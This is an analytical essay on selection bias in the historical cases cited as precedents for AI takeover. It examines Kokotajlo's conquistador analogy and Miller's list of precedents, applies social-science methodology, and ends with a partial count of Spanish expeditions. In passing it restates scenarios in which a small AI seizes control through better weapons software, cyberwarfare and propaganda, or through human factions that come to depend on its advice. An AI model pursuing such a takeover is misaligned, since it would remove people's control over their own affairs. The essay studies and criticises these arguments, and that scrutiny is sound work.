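# Selection bias in the historical precedents for AI takeover

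## The argument from conquest and the objection that its cases were hand-picked

In an AI takeover, one or more artificial intelligence systems would gain control over human affairs, and people would be unable to take it back. Nobody has seen one, so those who debate how likely it is often use analogies. A popular one comes from the sixteenth century, when some five hundred Spaniards under Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire and fewer than two hundred under Francisco Pizarro brought down the Inca empire. According to the conquest argument, if groups that small could overthrow states with millions of subjects, a small AI system that starts with little money and no army could perhaps overthrow today's states.

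Critics reply that people remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. Other expeditions ended in death or retreat, some wars dragged on without a result, and some conquerors adopted the language of the people they conquered. Anyone who looks only at the famous victories will overestimate how often a small force wins.

The dispute depends on the idea of a base rate, which is the share of comparable cases in which some outcome occurred. If forty expeditions set out to subdue a territory and ten managed it, the base rate of success is 25 percent. The forty expeditions are the reference class, the set of cases that someone treats as comparable. A different class can give a very different rate. The class could be Spanish expeditions to the Americas or all invasions by heavily outnumbered armies, and arithmetic alone cannot determine which of them an AI system belongs in. *AGI Catastrophe and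 Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) notes that on some accounts reference classes are the best place to start a forecast, however unintuitive they feel. Freitas-Groff knew of nobody who had tried to collect them for the risks of superhuman AI, largely because such a system has no real precedent.

Selection bias is the distortion that results when the cases studied differ systematically from the cases they are meant to represent. The critics of the conquest argument object to one kind, selection on the outcome, in which a writer chooses cases because of how they ended. In the made-up example above, a writer who picks three of the ten successes and none of the thirty failures gets a sample with a 100 percent success rate.

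### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

The best-known version of the conquest argument is Daniel Kokotajlo's (2020) essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, which the research group AI Impacts published on 29 February 2020. It argues against the view that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo said he had heard this view from Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, among others. On this view, a would-be conqueror must either start out enormous, like the United States or China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI project could grow that fast if AI systems began rapidly improving AI systems inside that one project, but people who hold the view expect such growth to spread across many projects at once. Kokotajlo gave the example of an AI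 that seizes North Korea and equips it with better drones, rockets and cyberweapons, which the view he opposed predicts the United States and China would crush together.

His answer was that history contains small forces that won anyway.

Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace, then defeated and absorbed a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. He lost many men fighting his way out of the city, and then launched a general uprising against the Aztecs. For the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo puts his force at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, with 16 cannons and 13 boats, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors with 400 boats. By those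 figures, Spaniards made up about one percent of the army that took the city.

Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than the Aztec one but was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro promised the emperor peace, then ambushed and captured him. He gave orders through the emperor for some months, killed him, and then ruled through puppets. One of the puppets, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spanish did not dominate the whole region until 1572.

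Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he got more help from home than either Spaniard did. In 1506 he helped his king draw up a plan to seize the strategic ports around the ocean and shut everyone else out of the trade. According to Kokotajlo, he had completed it by 1513. He had no plague or civil war to help him, and in several battles the other side had more cannons. His goal was also smaller than the Spaniards', since he wanted only the ports and not the empires behind them.

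Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that small forces can "occasionally" overrun large regions of the world, and do it quickly. The conquerors commanded a tiny fraction of the world's resources, had only somewhat better technology and cunning than their enemies, knew very little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves (Cortés was defying his superiors, and Pizarro's side fell into a civil war). He therefore argues that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberwarfare and propaganda might be enough, without swarms of tiny robots. Or a human faction might take advice from AI systems and eventually discover that they are in charge.

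The size of the Spaniards' advantage is debatable. At Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Filan asked from the audience whether armour that Aztec weapons could not pierce was already, in a sense, a godlike power, since its wearer could hurt others without being hurt. Kokotajlo granted part of the point. The answer affects which cases belong in the comparison, because expeditions with small advantages are comparable only if the Spaniards' advantage was also small.

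The essay's conclusion contains two claims, and the charge of cherry-picking weakens only the second. The first is that small forces can win. A single genuine example proves this, however anyone found it, so Cortés is a fair reply to someone who insists that a conqueror always needs more power than everyone else combined. But the army around Tenochtitlán was no longer small by May 1521. A defender of that view could say that Cortés won only after he had gathered something close to a match for his enemies, and that the interesting fact is how he gathered it. The second claim, "less implausible than people think", is about probability, and three victories are very weak evidence for it without a count of how many similar attempts were made.

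### His defence

Kokotajlo anticipated this objection. One of the possible explanations he lists for the three conquests is that he cherry-picked his case studies. He labels it a "wrong answer" and gives four reasons for rejecting it.

He first points out that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso came from the same small corner of Europe within a few years of each other, conquered in three separate places, and had dozens of somewhat less successful imitators. A writer could easily find three astonishing conquerors in all of history, Alexander and Genghis Khan among them, but he argues that this clustering is surely no coincidence.

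This does answer one crude version of the charge. If great conquests were freak events scattered at random through history, three of them would not cluster in Spain and Portugal. Something about Iberia in those years produced conquerors. But we can't infer the success rate from the cluster, because the number of conquerors a country produces also depends on how many expeditions it sends. A hundred expeditions with a one-in-ten chance of success yield about ten conquerors, and so do twelve or thirteen with a four-in-five chance. The dozens of imitators don't help establish the rate, since Kokotajlo again mentions only those who did well. The three cases are also not independent. Kokotajlo himself supposes that Pizarro, who more or less repeated Cortés's methods, learned from him.

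Next, Kokotajlo denies that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes", noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and both fell. Choosing the two largest empires avoids selection on the outcome, because the choice doesn't depend on who won. But a venture that succeeds only 22% of the time will still succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time, so two successes are consistent with anything from a modest success rate to near certainty. He is also counting empires, whereas the original claim was about attempts. He later roughly guessed that there were one or two failed attempts for every success of similar magnitude.

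He argues that there "weren't any other Indian Oceans" for the Portuguese to fail at conquering. That is true, but it treats the whole ocean as a single trial, which succeeded. Afonso's campaign consisted of many assaults on many ports, each of which could succeed or fail, and Portuguese captains also sailed to places outside the plan. Counting by port or by campaign would produce a list of outcomes that could include failures.

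The last and most interesting reason is how Kokotajlo found Afonso, whom he had not heard of until the morning he began writing. He had Cortés and Pizarro and wanted a third example. Based on those two, he predicted that similar things would have been happening elsewhere in the world at about that time, and he found Afonso when he looked. A prediction made before the search is stronger evidence than a story fitted afterwards, and this one gave some test of whether the pattern held outside the Americas. Cortés and Pizarro both fought there among peoples whom Old World diseases were killing, so a sceptic could have attributed their success to American conditions. Afonso fought in Asia, where he had no such help from disease.

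As evidence about how often small forces win, though, the discovery is worth very little. Kokotajlo went looking for a success, and his prediction could fail only if there was no other success to find. Suppose Spain and Portugal launched fifty other expeditions in the period, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a spectacular victory. The chance that at least one came off is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If each had an even chance instead, the figure is 100 percent for all practical purposes. So the search would very probably have turned up an Afonso in either world, the one where nineteen ventures in twenty fail and the one where half of them succeed. (The fifty is an invention for the sake of the sum.)

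Kokotajlo acknowledged that his research was thin, since he was not a historian and had worked from Wikipedia. In the forum discussion, he also admitted to a vague worry, which he likened to a conspiracy theory, that the conquistadors had all just been lucky and that some selection effect made their luck look like a pattern. In a later note on the essay, he reported that he had since read "three giant history books" and stood by his original claims. That reading bore mainly on a different dispute, over how much disease had contributed to the conquests. It could not do much to answer the charge of cherry-picking, because studying the same three victories in more depth does not add any cases.

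### What the critics asked for

Kokotajlo also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI risk, and the moderators promoted it as a common reference for an analogy that people had been using loosely. Several readers responded with more examples of successful conquerors. One suggested Napoleon. Another told the story of Robert Clive, whom the British East India Company sent to Bengal with instructions to set up a modest trading post and stay out of local politics. Clive instead bribed his way to a victory at Plassey that gave the Company a grip on the province. One of the few counterexamples readers offered was Japan, which faced far stronger Western powers in the 1850s and kept its independence.

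The plainest version of the objection came in May 2020, when a commenter told Kokotajlo that he was in effect arguing from a biased sample. Kokotajlo's essay had credited the conquests in part to exceptional cunning. The commenter replied that exceptional leaders turn up by chance, so a theory that relies on them also relies on luck, and judging how much requires looking at the expeditions that failed. Juan Ponce de León, for example, was fatally wounded in a fight with the inhabitants of Florida while trying to plant a colony there, in Cortés's own lifetime. A proper answer to the objection would require cataloguing and analysing every militarized expedition to the New World, not only the most successful ones.

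Kokotajlo replied that he would love to know more about the failures. He thought the Spaniards must have had more than luck on their side, unless his guess at the number of failures was wrong by orders of magnitude. As for exceptional leaders, he readily admitted that Cortés and Malinche, the Nahua woman who interpreted for Cortés, were unusually capable people, but said he wasn't worried about AI less capable than those two.

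That last reply is reasonable, but it changes the question to how often small expeditions succeed under leaders as able as Cortés. Answering it requires knowing how able the leaders of the failed expeditions were, which is hard to judge because historians tend to call leaders brilliant only after the outcome is known. Had Cortés died on the night he fled Tenochtitlán, he might well be remembered as a reckless man who got his soldiers killed.

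Matthew Barnett, whom Kokotajlo credits in the essay for pushback on disease, wanted a broad survey of military campaigns. Another critic, metaphorhacker, who blogs about metaphor, urged Kokotajlo to look at where the Europeans had failed as well as where they had succeeded. The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, whose political fragmentation made them harder to conquer. The Portuguese became one minor player among many in India and achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China. The critic also doubted that the successes were as great as they seemed. Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed two young and hated empires with the help of local allies, but most of the people in those lands came under real Spanish control only much later, so calling the two men conquerors meant accepting their own propaganda.

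Kokotajlo defended the word "conquest", answering that if the Spanish did not conquer the Aztecs, then Alexander did not conquer Persia. He cared about the moment when the locals lost any realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences took another century to arrive. This suits his purpose, since the same moment is the one to fear with AI. But it is harder to date than the fall of a city, which historians can usually establish, because deciding when resistance became hopeless requires a judgement about things that did not happen. Someone who knows that the Spaniards stayed for three hundred years will be tempted to put that moment early.

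These critics asked for different lists. A catalogue of New World expeditions would count attempts, and show how often people who set out to conquer succeeded. A survey of where Europeans did and did not get their way would count places, including places like China where hardly anyone tried. Barnett's survey of campaigns would include wars unrelated to European expansion. Each list could give a different base rate, and none of the critics produced one. They showed that Kokotajlo's sample lacked a denominator, which is a real fault. But naming only failures also selects on the outcome, and pointing to Florida and the Maya does not establish that the denominator is large.

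### A longer list of winners

The habit continued six years later. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026) pairs thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong with historical cases that he considers similar. The section on takeover includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, along with the British in Australia, the Normans, the Scramble for Africa, the Bolsheviks, the Manchus in China, the East India Company and Bismarck. It also includes invasive species on islands, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board removed him. A final paragraph adds Napoleon, Deng Xiaoping, Lee Kuan Yew, Genghis Khan, Julius Caesar and Alexander.

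In each of these cases the more capable party gets its way, at least for a time. The list is much longer and far more varied than Kokotajlo's, which rules out the complaint that takeovers happened only to the Aztecs. But the extra length adds almost no evidence about how often the more capable party succeeds, because the list admits only successes. Miller counts even the defeats as support, taking Napoleon's removal by an enormous coalition and Caesar's stabbing by senators as signs of how much effort it takes to stop such men.

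Miller's conclusion has the same problem. He observes that the losers in his stories repeatedly let a more capable force inside their defences, as the Aztec nobles did when they invited Cortés into the capital. His method of collecting cases leaves out rulers who let powerful strangers in and came to no harm, so it can't show whether letting them in is a fatal mistake.

Good stories are also more likely to end up in catalogues like this, because people pass them on. In the comments on the essay, a reader questioned Miller's story of a Soviet factory that made huge, useless nails to meet its plan, and others traced it to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. An economist in the thread said he had heard the example many times.

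Some critics of the colonial analogy object to the comparison itself rather than to the choice of cases. Niko_Movich, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum to Roman Yampolskiy's image of "guns against sticks", objects that disease did the worst of the damage to indigenous peoples and that AI has no desire for territory or goals of its own. Even a complete record of every expedition would not settle this dispute, because it is about whether AI resembles a conqueror.

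One reader thanked Miller for what would become a "go-to reference" whenever someone asked how an AI could take over. Another asked about the defences that had held, pointing out that large animals flourish despite cancer and parasites, most companies serve their shareholders tolerably well, and most governments are not controlled by their own national guard. A reply agreed that including successful defences would have made the piece stronger. The critic had left Miller another option, which was to argue that whatever protects bodies and societies from such attacks would not work against a superintelligence. If Miller could show that, he would have much less need of a base rate from history, but his case would then rest on the nature of AI, and Cortés would serve mostly as an illustration.

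## How picking cases by their outcome distorts the evidence

Political scientists argued over the same fault in their own work in the 1990s. To explain revolutions, they studied countries that had had one, and to explain rapid growth, they studied the fastest-growing countries. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the conclusions of several admired studies of this kind on cases they had left out.

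In her example, countries A and B grew quickly and countries C to G did not. A researcher who studies only A and B can learn what those two have in common, but that is "only half the information needed". The researcher also needs to know whether C to G lacked it. Cortés and Pizarro both had steel weapons and horses, and both took an emperor captive. We can't tell whether any of these advantages explains their victories without knowing how many defeated expeditions also had them.

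Geddes's most detailed example concerns trade unions. Several scholars noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico tightly controlled their workers while their economies boomed, and concluded that controlling labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how harshly they treated unions and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. The scores accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries, but only 7 percent across the developing world, where harsher treatment went with slightly slower growth. She cautioned that so crude a test could not disprove the theory, because other factors might be hiding a real effect.

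A regional specialist could choose the seven East Asian countries without looking at growth and still end up selecting for it, because East Asian economies grew by 5.2 percent a year on average, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. Kokotajlo's choice of the two largest American empires has a similar problem. Once someone has settled on the Americas, picking the largest empires doesn't depend on who won, but people think of the Americas because the empires there fell.

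In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a textbook on research methods, Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba advised researchers to avoid studies in which every case has the same outcome. They wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes" of that outcome until the researcher looks at cases that turned out differently. David Collier and James Mahoney thought this went too far. In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), they pointed out that the textbook itself later accepts such a study as a first step that can suggest hypotheses. A close look at one or two cases can also teach a researcher enough about a poorly understood event to define and measure it properly, which a hasty comparison of many cases may not.

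### Two worlds with the same winners

In each of two imaginary worlds, 100 expeditions set out and 20 succeed. All 20 have a technical edge over their enemies, such as better armour. The worlds differ only in how many of the 80 failed expeditions also have that edge, which a study of the successes alone would miss.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Expeditions with the edge | 80 | 20 |
| Successes among them | 20 | 20 |
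| Expeditions without the edge | 20 | 80 |
| Successes among them | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate with the edge | 25% | 100% |

A historian who writes only about the 20 victories will write the same book in both worlds, and will be tempted to conclude that the edge wins wars. That conclusion is right in world B but wrong in world A, where the edge fails three times out of four.

To tell the two worlds apart, a reader has to find out how the losers were equipped, because neither the 20 victories nor the number of failures, 80 in both, distinguishes them. In world A, 60 of the 80 failures had the edge, so a reader who looks up three failures at random will find at least one well-equipped loser about 99 percent of the time, and one is enough to rule out world B. Real history is messier, because an edge comes in degrees and accounts of a defeat may not mention it, but a few defeats chosen at random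 can still settle the question.

Collier and Mahoney suggest another option for researchers mainly interested in successes, which is to choose cases by a suspected cause. Here they would collect every expedition with the edge and count how many won, which gives the right answer in each world. The method works only if the cause is not partly a result of success. Armour brought from Spain meets this condition, but local allies may not, because people tend to join an army that is already winning. A researcher who collected only expeditions with many allies would then partly be selecting for winners again.

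### Why small advantages look sufficient

Selecting cases by their outcome inflates the success rate and can also make a cause seem to matter less than it does. Collier and Mahoney illustrate the second effect with a made-up set of cases scored on a cause and an outcome. Across all the cases, each extra point on the cause goes with 0.77 extra points on the outcome. Among only the cases with an outcome of 120 or more, the figure drops to 0.18. A case with a weak cause can reach 120 only if something the researcher has not measured raises its outcome by an unusual amount. The selected cases therefore include many that were raised in this way, which hides much of the measured cause's effect.

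Two dice can illustrate the mechanism. One die sets an expedition's advantage in arms and skill, the other sets its luck, and the expedition succeeds if the total is ten or more. An expedition with an advantage of 4 succeeds only if its luck is 6, which happens one time in six, while an expedition with an advantage of 6 succeeds half the time. Among the successful expeditions, those with an advantage of 4 have a total of 10 and those with an advantage of 6 have an average total of 11. Two extra points of advantage therefore seem to add only one point to the total, although across all expeditions they add two. The successful expeditions also had an average luck of 5.3, compared with 3.5 for all expeditions.

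This affects Kokotajlo's inference that a modest superiority can be enough to win. It can be, but winners with a modest advantage tend to have been very lucky, because expeditions with a modest advantage and ordinary luck are not on the list. Cortés may have defeated the Spaniards sent to arrest him through skill or luck, and his case alone can't show how such a gamble usually ends.

Studying a few extreme cases closely can also lead to what Collier and Mahoney call "complexification based on extreme cases". A scholar who does this will usually find a remarkable combination of causes behind the events. The combination may be real, but it is a mistake to assume that it explains ordinary cases too. They add that tracing the events within each case in more detail, as historians often do, does not remove the bias. The added detail improves the account of those cases but does not make them more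 typical.

Their cautions also apply to critics of a biased sample. Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, in which foreign military pressure helps set off the crisis. Among Latin American countries with the social structure the theory requires, Geddes found seven serious defeats in war that were not followed by a revolution within twenty years, two revolutions without such a defeat, and one case that fit the theory, Bolivia. Collier and Mahoney replied that Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded the revolutions in Mexico and Bolivia. If causes work differently in the added cases, a different result does not prove that the original sample was biased.

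They also doubted the growth example. Keeping only fast growers should weaken the link between a cause and growth, as it did in the made-up data, but Geddes found a stronger link among the East Asian countries than in the wider sample. They suspected that her choice of countries and her scoring of Chile and Argentina explained much of the contrast.

A critic who adds failed expeditions to those of Cortés and Pizarro likewise has to show that the failures were comparable attempts, with the same kinds of causes at work, before using them to lower the success rate. Settlers who starved on an empty coast, for example, are not evidence about whether 500 soldiers can bring down an empire.

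### From the expedition to the essay

An essayist who picks famous conquests is choosing from cases that other people's choices have already filtered. Most of the choices in this process favor successes over failures.

Commanders avoid attacking targets that look hopeless when they can, so the record of attempts omits many attacks that would have failed. The success rate among attempts is therefore higher than the rate a random small band would achieve against a random state. Some easy successes are missing too, because a ruler who gives in to a threat never faces an expedition. Research on deterrence has a similar problem. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that case studies of international crises deal almost entirely with deterrence that failed, and a threat that works may leave no crisis to study. Attackers' choice of targets does not bias an estimate of how often attempts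 succeed, but it makes states look more vulnerable than they are if the strong ones scare attackers away.

Next, an expedition has to leave a record. Cirone and Spirling note in *Turning History into Data* that authors choose what to write down, governments choose what to publish, and elites choose which records to keep, so the surviving records are probably not a random sample. A party that drowns or starves inland sends no letters home, and the people who saw its end may have had no writing. Missing failures like these push the apparent success rate up. But successes can go missing too. Raiders or settlers sometimes destroyed a small people who left no account of it, and the destroyers may have had no reason to write one. Leaving out these victories by small forces pushes the apparent success rate down. Nobody can say how many there were, because no record of them survives.

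Fame is a later filter, and it depends on surprise as well as success. A few hundred men who bring down an empire make a better story than a few hundred who die trying, which raises the apparent success rate of small forces against empires, the cases that the conquest argument uses. A victory is also more surprising when the force is small, so the famous conquerors probably led smaller forces than conquerors usually did. But dramatic disasters can become famous too, while routine victories over villages are soon forgotten, so an estimate of the success rate of all colonial violence based on famous episodes could be too low.

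Historians and publishers then choose which famous episodes get long, readable books. The conquest of Mexico, with its captive emperor, night escape and siege, provides much more material than an expedition that landed, ran short of food and sailed home. This choice therefore also favours success.

The essayist makes the last selection of cases. Someone who wants to argue that small forces can win looks for small forces that won, as Kokotajlo did when he looked for a third conqueror, which brings the apparent success rate to 100 percent. A critic who cites only disasters is also selecting by outcome, and gets an apparent success rate of zero.

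Several mild filters in a row can badly distort the evidence. Suppose that one expedition in five succeeded, so the odds of success were 1:4. Suppose also that a success is twice as likely as a failure to pass each of four filters: leaving a record, becoming famous, getting into books and being chosen by an essayist. The odds double each time, from 1:4 to 2:4, 4:4, 8:4 and 16:4, so four out of five cases that reach the reader are successes. If the first filter ran the other way, and a success were half as likely as a failure to leave a record, half the cases that reach the reader would be successes. Lost successes can therefore offset the other filters, but in this example the reader would see the true rate only if a success were an eighth as likely as a failure to leave a record.

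Kokotajlo's brief worry that the conquistadors had merely been lucky involved an anthropic selection effect, which arises when people can observe only the kinds of history that produce observers like them. If people would be writing essays about AI only in worlds where the conquistadors got lucky, every such essayist would find lucky conquistadors in the past, however poor their chances had been. This can't be tested directly. But the effect would apply only to conquests on which later history depended. Minor expeditions could fail without changing who is around to study them, so their results would still reflect the real odds, which is one more reason to count them.

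### Kokotajlo reads Prescott

After his essay drew attention, Kokotajlo turned to a volume of about 1,400 pages containing William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Before he had read far, he took a precaution that few people who use historical analogies take. He published predictions about what he would conclude, most with a stated level of confidence, so that he could not later bend the facts to fit what he already thought.

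Before reading Prescott, he was 80 percent confident that he would end up giving Cortés a better than one-in-ten chance of winning even without the epidemic. Afterward he thought the chance was definitely above that and possibly above one in two, because Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. This reasoning estimates a probability from a single case by asking what would have happened otherwise, which Collier and Mahoney consider a legitimate use of studies without contrasting cases. But the estimate is for a man who had already reached the capital and seized its ruler, so it leaves out the chance that an expedition like his would never get that far.

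Kokotajlo had also predicted that he would find at least three serious mistakes by the Inca rulers, and he found three. They let Pizarro past their forts, walked unarmed into his ambush, and kept obeying their emperor after Pizarro captured him. Those mistakes may explain the defeat, but rulers who drove invaders off may have made just as many. Kokotajlo could not have checked this in Prescott's two histories, because both are about conquests that succeeded.

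Metaphorhacker also told Kokotajlo that a history from Prescott's period was a poor guide, and recommended newer works, including Matthew Restall on the myths of the Spanish conquest, John Thornton on the Atlantic world, and J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*. Kokotajlo thought Restall and Thornton looked worth reading, but from the blogger's summaries he suspected that the newer books were more tendentious than Prescott, who was at least mainly trying to recount events. Metaphorhacker answered that anyone who recounts events has to choose which ones to include and what to stress.

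In *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, Ian Lustick (1996) makes the same point about scholars who use history to test theories. Historians' accounts of a period differ in their facts and in the unstated theories used to decide what was important. Researchers tend to find an account more convincing when it matches the theory they are testing, so they can end up with a biased sample without consciously leaving anything out. Lustick proposes studying the pattern of disagreement among historians instead of treating one account as the record. *The Problem of History Revisited*, a later essay, turns this into working rules, such as relying mainly on recent work by professional historians and explaining why one interpretation is preferable where they disagree.

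By those rules Prescott was a weak choice, and a newer book might well have changed Kokotajlo's view of how the Spaniards won, or of how much they controlled afterwards. But he would have needed a different kind of book to find the expeditions that failed.

### What a list of winners can establish

Cases picked for their success can refute a claim that success is impossible, and they can also test a claim about what success requires. Douglas Dion defends selection on the outcome for this second purpose in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it. To find out whether a crisis of the state is necessary for a social revolution, a researcher should collect revolutions and check whether each had a crisis. Crises that led to no revolution are irrelevant, because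 a condition can be necessary without always producing the outcome. King, Keohane and Verba advise researchers to choose cases so that the suspected cause varies, without regard to the outcome. Dion considers this exactly the wrong strategy for testing a necessary condition.

Kokotajlo's conquerors can show that some factors were not necessary for success. Prescott convinced him that the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlán had been extremely important, and he wondered whether they could have won without it. Pizarro toppled the Inca empire without relying on ships in the fighting, so a fleet can't be necessary for bringing down a large American empire, though it may have been necessary in Mexico. Afonso's conquests likewise show that an epidemic was not necessary, but only for seizing ports.

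The same logic can expose a bad argument that the conquerors' advantages were unnecessary. Dion discusses Richard Lebow's study of thirteen international crises in which one side tested the other's resolve. Lebow named four conditions as necessary for deterrence to succeed. He found that deterrence had failed in eight crises where all four held, and concluded that deterrence theory was wrong. According to Dion, this showed only that the conditions were not sufficient. Similarly, a critic who finds ten beaten expeditions with steel and horses has shown that these do not guarantee victory, but not that an invader could do without them.

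Passing such a test means little, however, when there are only a few cases. Every success in both imaginary worlds had the technical edge, so the claim that the edge is necessary survives in both. But in world A, four in five expeditions had the edge, so any three picked at random, winners or losers, would all have it about half the time. In world B, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The edge therefore had to be rare for three winners with it to be good evidence that conquerors need it, and a researcher can't tell how rare it was without looking at the failures. Methodologists have also disputed Dion's procedure. In 2002, Jason Seawright proposed a rival test based on Bayesian statistics, in which each new case raises or lowers the probability of a theory. *Watching Your Posterior* (2002) describes this test as a fundamental critique of Dion's approach and several others.

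For the conquest argument to make takeover by a small AI system look likely, a modest advantage must give a force a good chance of winning, not just be necessary for winning. An expedition that had steel, horses and an able commander and still failed would be evidence against this, but a list of winners can't include one.

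## Spanish expeditions in the Americas, counted with the failures

Many sixteenth-century Spanish expeditions had steel, horses and able commanders and still failed. Counting them is a way to test two claims Kokotajlo made in the forum exchange of May 2020. He guessed that there were "between one and two" failures for every success of similar magnitude, meaning a similar initial investment. He also counted two Spanish successes out of two against the largest American empires, both of which he took to have fallen on the first attempt.

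Few of these expeditions involved a royal army. In *Los conquistadores*, Restall and Fernández-Armesto (2013) call their leaders armed entrepreneurs. A leader found investors, recruited followers with a promise of plunder instead of wages, and usually obtained a royal licence, or *capitulación*, to explore, conquer or settle a particular territory. If he succeeded, he could hope to govern it. *El sistema de capitulaciones en el descubrimiento y conquista del Nuevo Mundo* (Fernández Sotelo, 1989) explains that the king risked little, because the licence holder paid for everything and owed the Crown a share of the proceeds. The many private ventures launched this way had similar equipment and aims, so they are easier to compare than most episodes in military history.

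### Narváez, de Soto and the Montejos

Pánfilo de Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba, and in 1520 he commanded the Spanish force that Cortés defeated and absorbed in Mexico. In December 1526 he obtained his own licence for the northern coast of the Gulf of Mexico, and the following June he left Spain with five ships and about 600 people. About 140 of them deserted in Santo Domingo, and a hurricane in Cuba destroyed two ships and killed about 60 people. Narváez landed near Tampa Bay in April 1528 with about 400 people. His treasurer, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, urged him to stay with the ships, but Narváez marched inland with 300 men and sent the ships ahead to find a harbour, and the two parties never met again.

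Local people had told Narváez of gold in Apalachee, near present-day Tallahassee. He got there after two months and found plenty of maize but no gold. Apalachee archers harassed his men, and Cabeza de Vaca, who wrote the main account of the expedition, reported that good armour did not always stop their arrows. Spanish armour, whose protection Filan had compared to a godlike power, was less effective in Florida than in Mexico. The Spaniards retreated to the coast, where they ate their horses, forged nails out of stirrups and spurs, and built five boats to carry about 240 men. Storms scattered the boats on the way west, and Narváez's drifted out to sea. About 80 men came ashore on the coast of Texas, and only about 15 of those lived until spring. Of the 300 who had marched inland, four reached Spanish-held Mexico, in 1536.

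Hernando de Soto was even better qualified, because he had ridden with Pizarro in Peru and gone home rich. His licence of 1537 allowed him to take 50 enslaved Africans duty-free. José Luis Cortés writes in *El esclavo negro, colonizador de América* that the Crown promised de Soto another 50 if he succeeded. De Soto landed in Florida in May 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses.

De Soto used the method that had worked in Peru, seizing a local ruler and demanding food and porters in the captive's name. But each ruler commanded only a limited territory, so he had to start again in each new one. In October 1540, at the walled town of Mabila in present-day Alabama, the chief Tascalusa and his allies attacked him. The Spaniards burned the town and, by their own accounts, killed at least 2,500 people, but they lost some 20 men and most of their baggage. Supply ships were waiting on the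 coast, a few days' march away, but de Soto turned north, apparently because he feared his men would desert if they saw a ship.

Chickasaw fighters burned de Soto's camp the next spring. He crossed the Mississippi, found nothing he wanted on the far side, and died of a fever in May 1542. His men tried to reach Mexico by land, gave up, built boats and went down the river under attack. About 310 of them reached the Spanish settlement of Pánuco in September 1543. De Soto had won most of his battles, and about half his men survived, but the expedition left no settlement.

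Francisco de Montejo, who had gone to Mexico with Cortés in 1519, spent much of the next two decades trying to conquer Yucatán. He landed on the east coast in 1527 with perhaps 400 men, many of whom soon died of disease and hunger. He marched north with some of the rest and won at least two battles. The Spaniards claimed to have killed 1,200 Maya in one of them. But when he got back to his base, only about a dozen of the 40 men he had left there were alive, and all 20 at a second post were dead. He gave up on the east coast in 1528.

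In 1531 Montejo tried again from the west, with a base at Campeche. His son founded a Spanish town among the ruins of Chichén Itzá. The Maya there stopped supplying food and besieged him until he escaped at night. Many of the remaining soldiers then left when they heard about the gold in Peru, and by 1535 the Spaniards had abandoned the peninsula. Pizarro's success helped cause Montejo's failure, so the two attempts can't be treated as independent trials.

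The younger Montejo returned in 1540 and gathered 300 to 400 men. This time the Maya ruler of Maní joined him. Montejo founded Mérida in January 1542, and by 1547 the Spaniards had put down a large revolt and held the north of the peninsula. Maya kingdoms further south stayed independent far longer.

By 1536, the Spanish had tried twice to conquer Yucatán and failed both times. By 1547, they had succeeded once in three attempts. Counting the whole effort as a single attempt gives one success in one attempt, after twenty years.

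### Twenty-three attempts

The table below begins after the settlement of Hispaniola, from which Spaniards launched many of the early expeditions. Columbus brought more than a thousand settlers to the island in 1493. According to the encyclopedia article *Conquests and Colonization*, most died or went home disillusioned, but Taíno chiefs had at first welcomed the Spaniards, who gained a permanent foothold without a full-scale conquest.

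An attempt counts as a strict success if it gave Spaniards control of most of the people in the target territory within about ten years, and Spain kept that control. It counts as a generous success if it left at least one lasting Spanish settlement in the region. The numbers are rounded from accounts that often disagree.

| Date | Leader | Spaniards at the start | Target | Result | Strict | Generous |
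|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1508 | Ponce de León | 50 | Puerto Rico | Lasting control | Yes | Yes |
| 1509–10 | Ojeda | 300 | Urabá (Colombia) | Abandoned | No | No |
| 1509–11 | Nicuesa | 700 | Veragua (Panama) | Most died | No | No |
| 1511 | Velázquez | 300 | Cuba | Lasting control | Yes | Yes |
| 1517 | Hernández de Córdoba | 110 | Coast of Yucatán | Maya drove them off | No | No |
| 1519–21 | Cortés | 500 | Aztec empire | Lasting control | Yes | Yes |
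| 1521 | Ponce de León | 200 | Florida | Leader fatally wounded | No | No |
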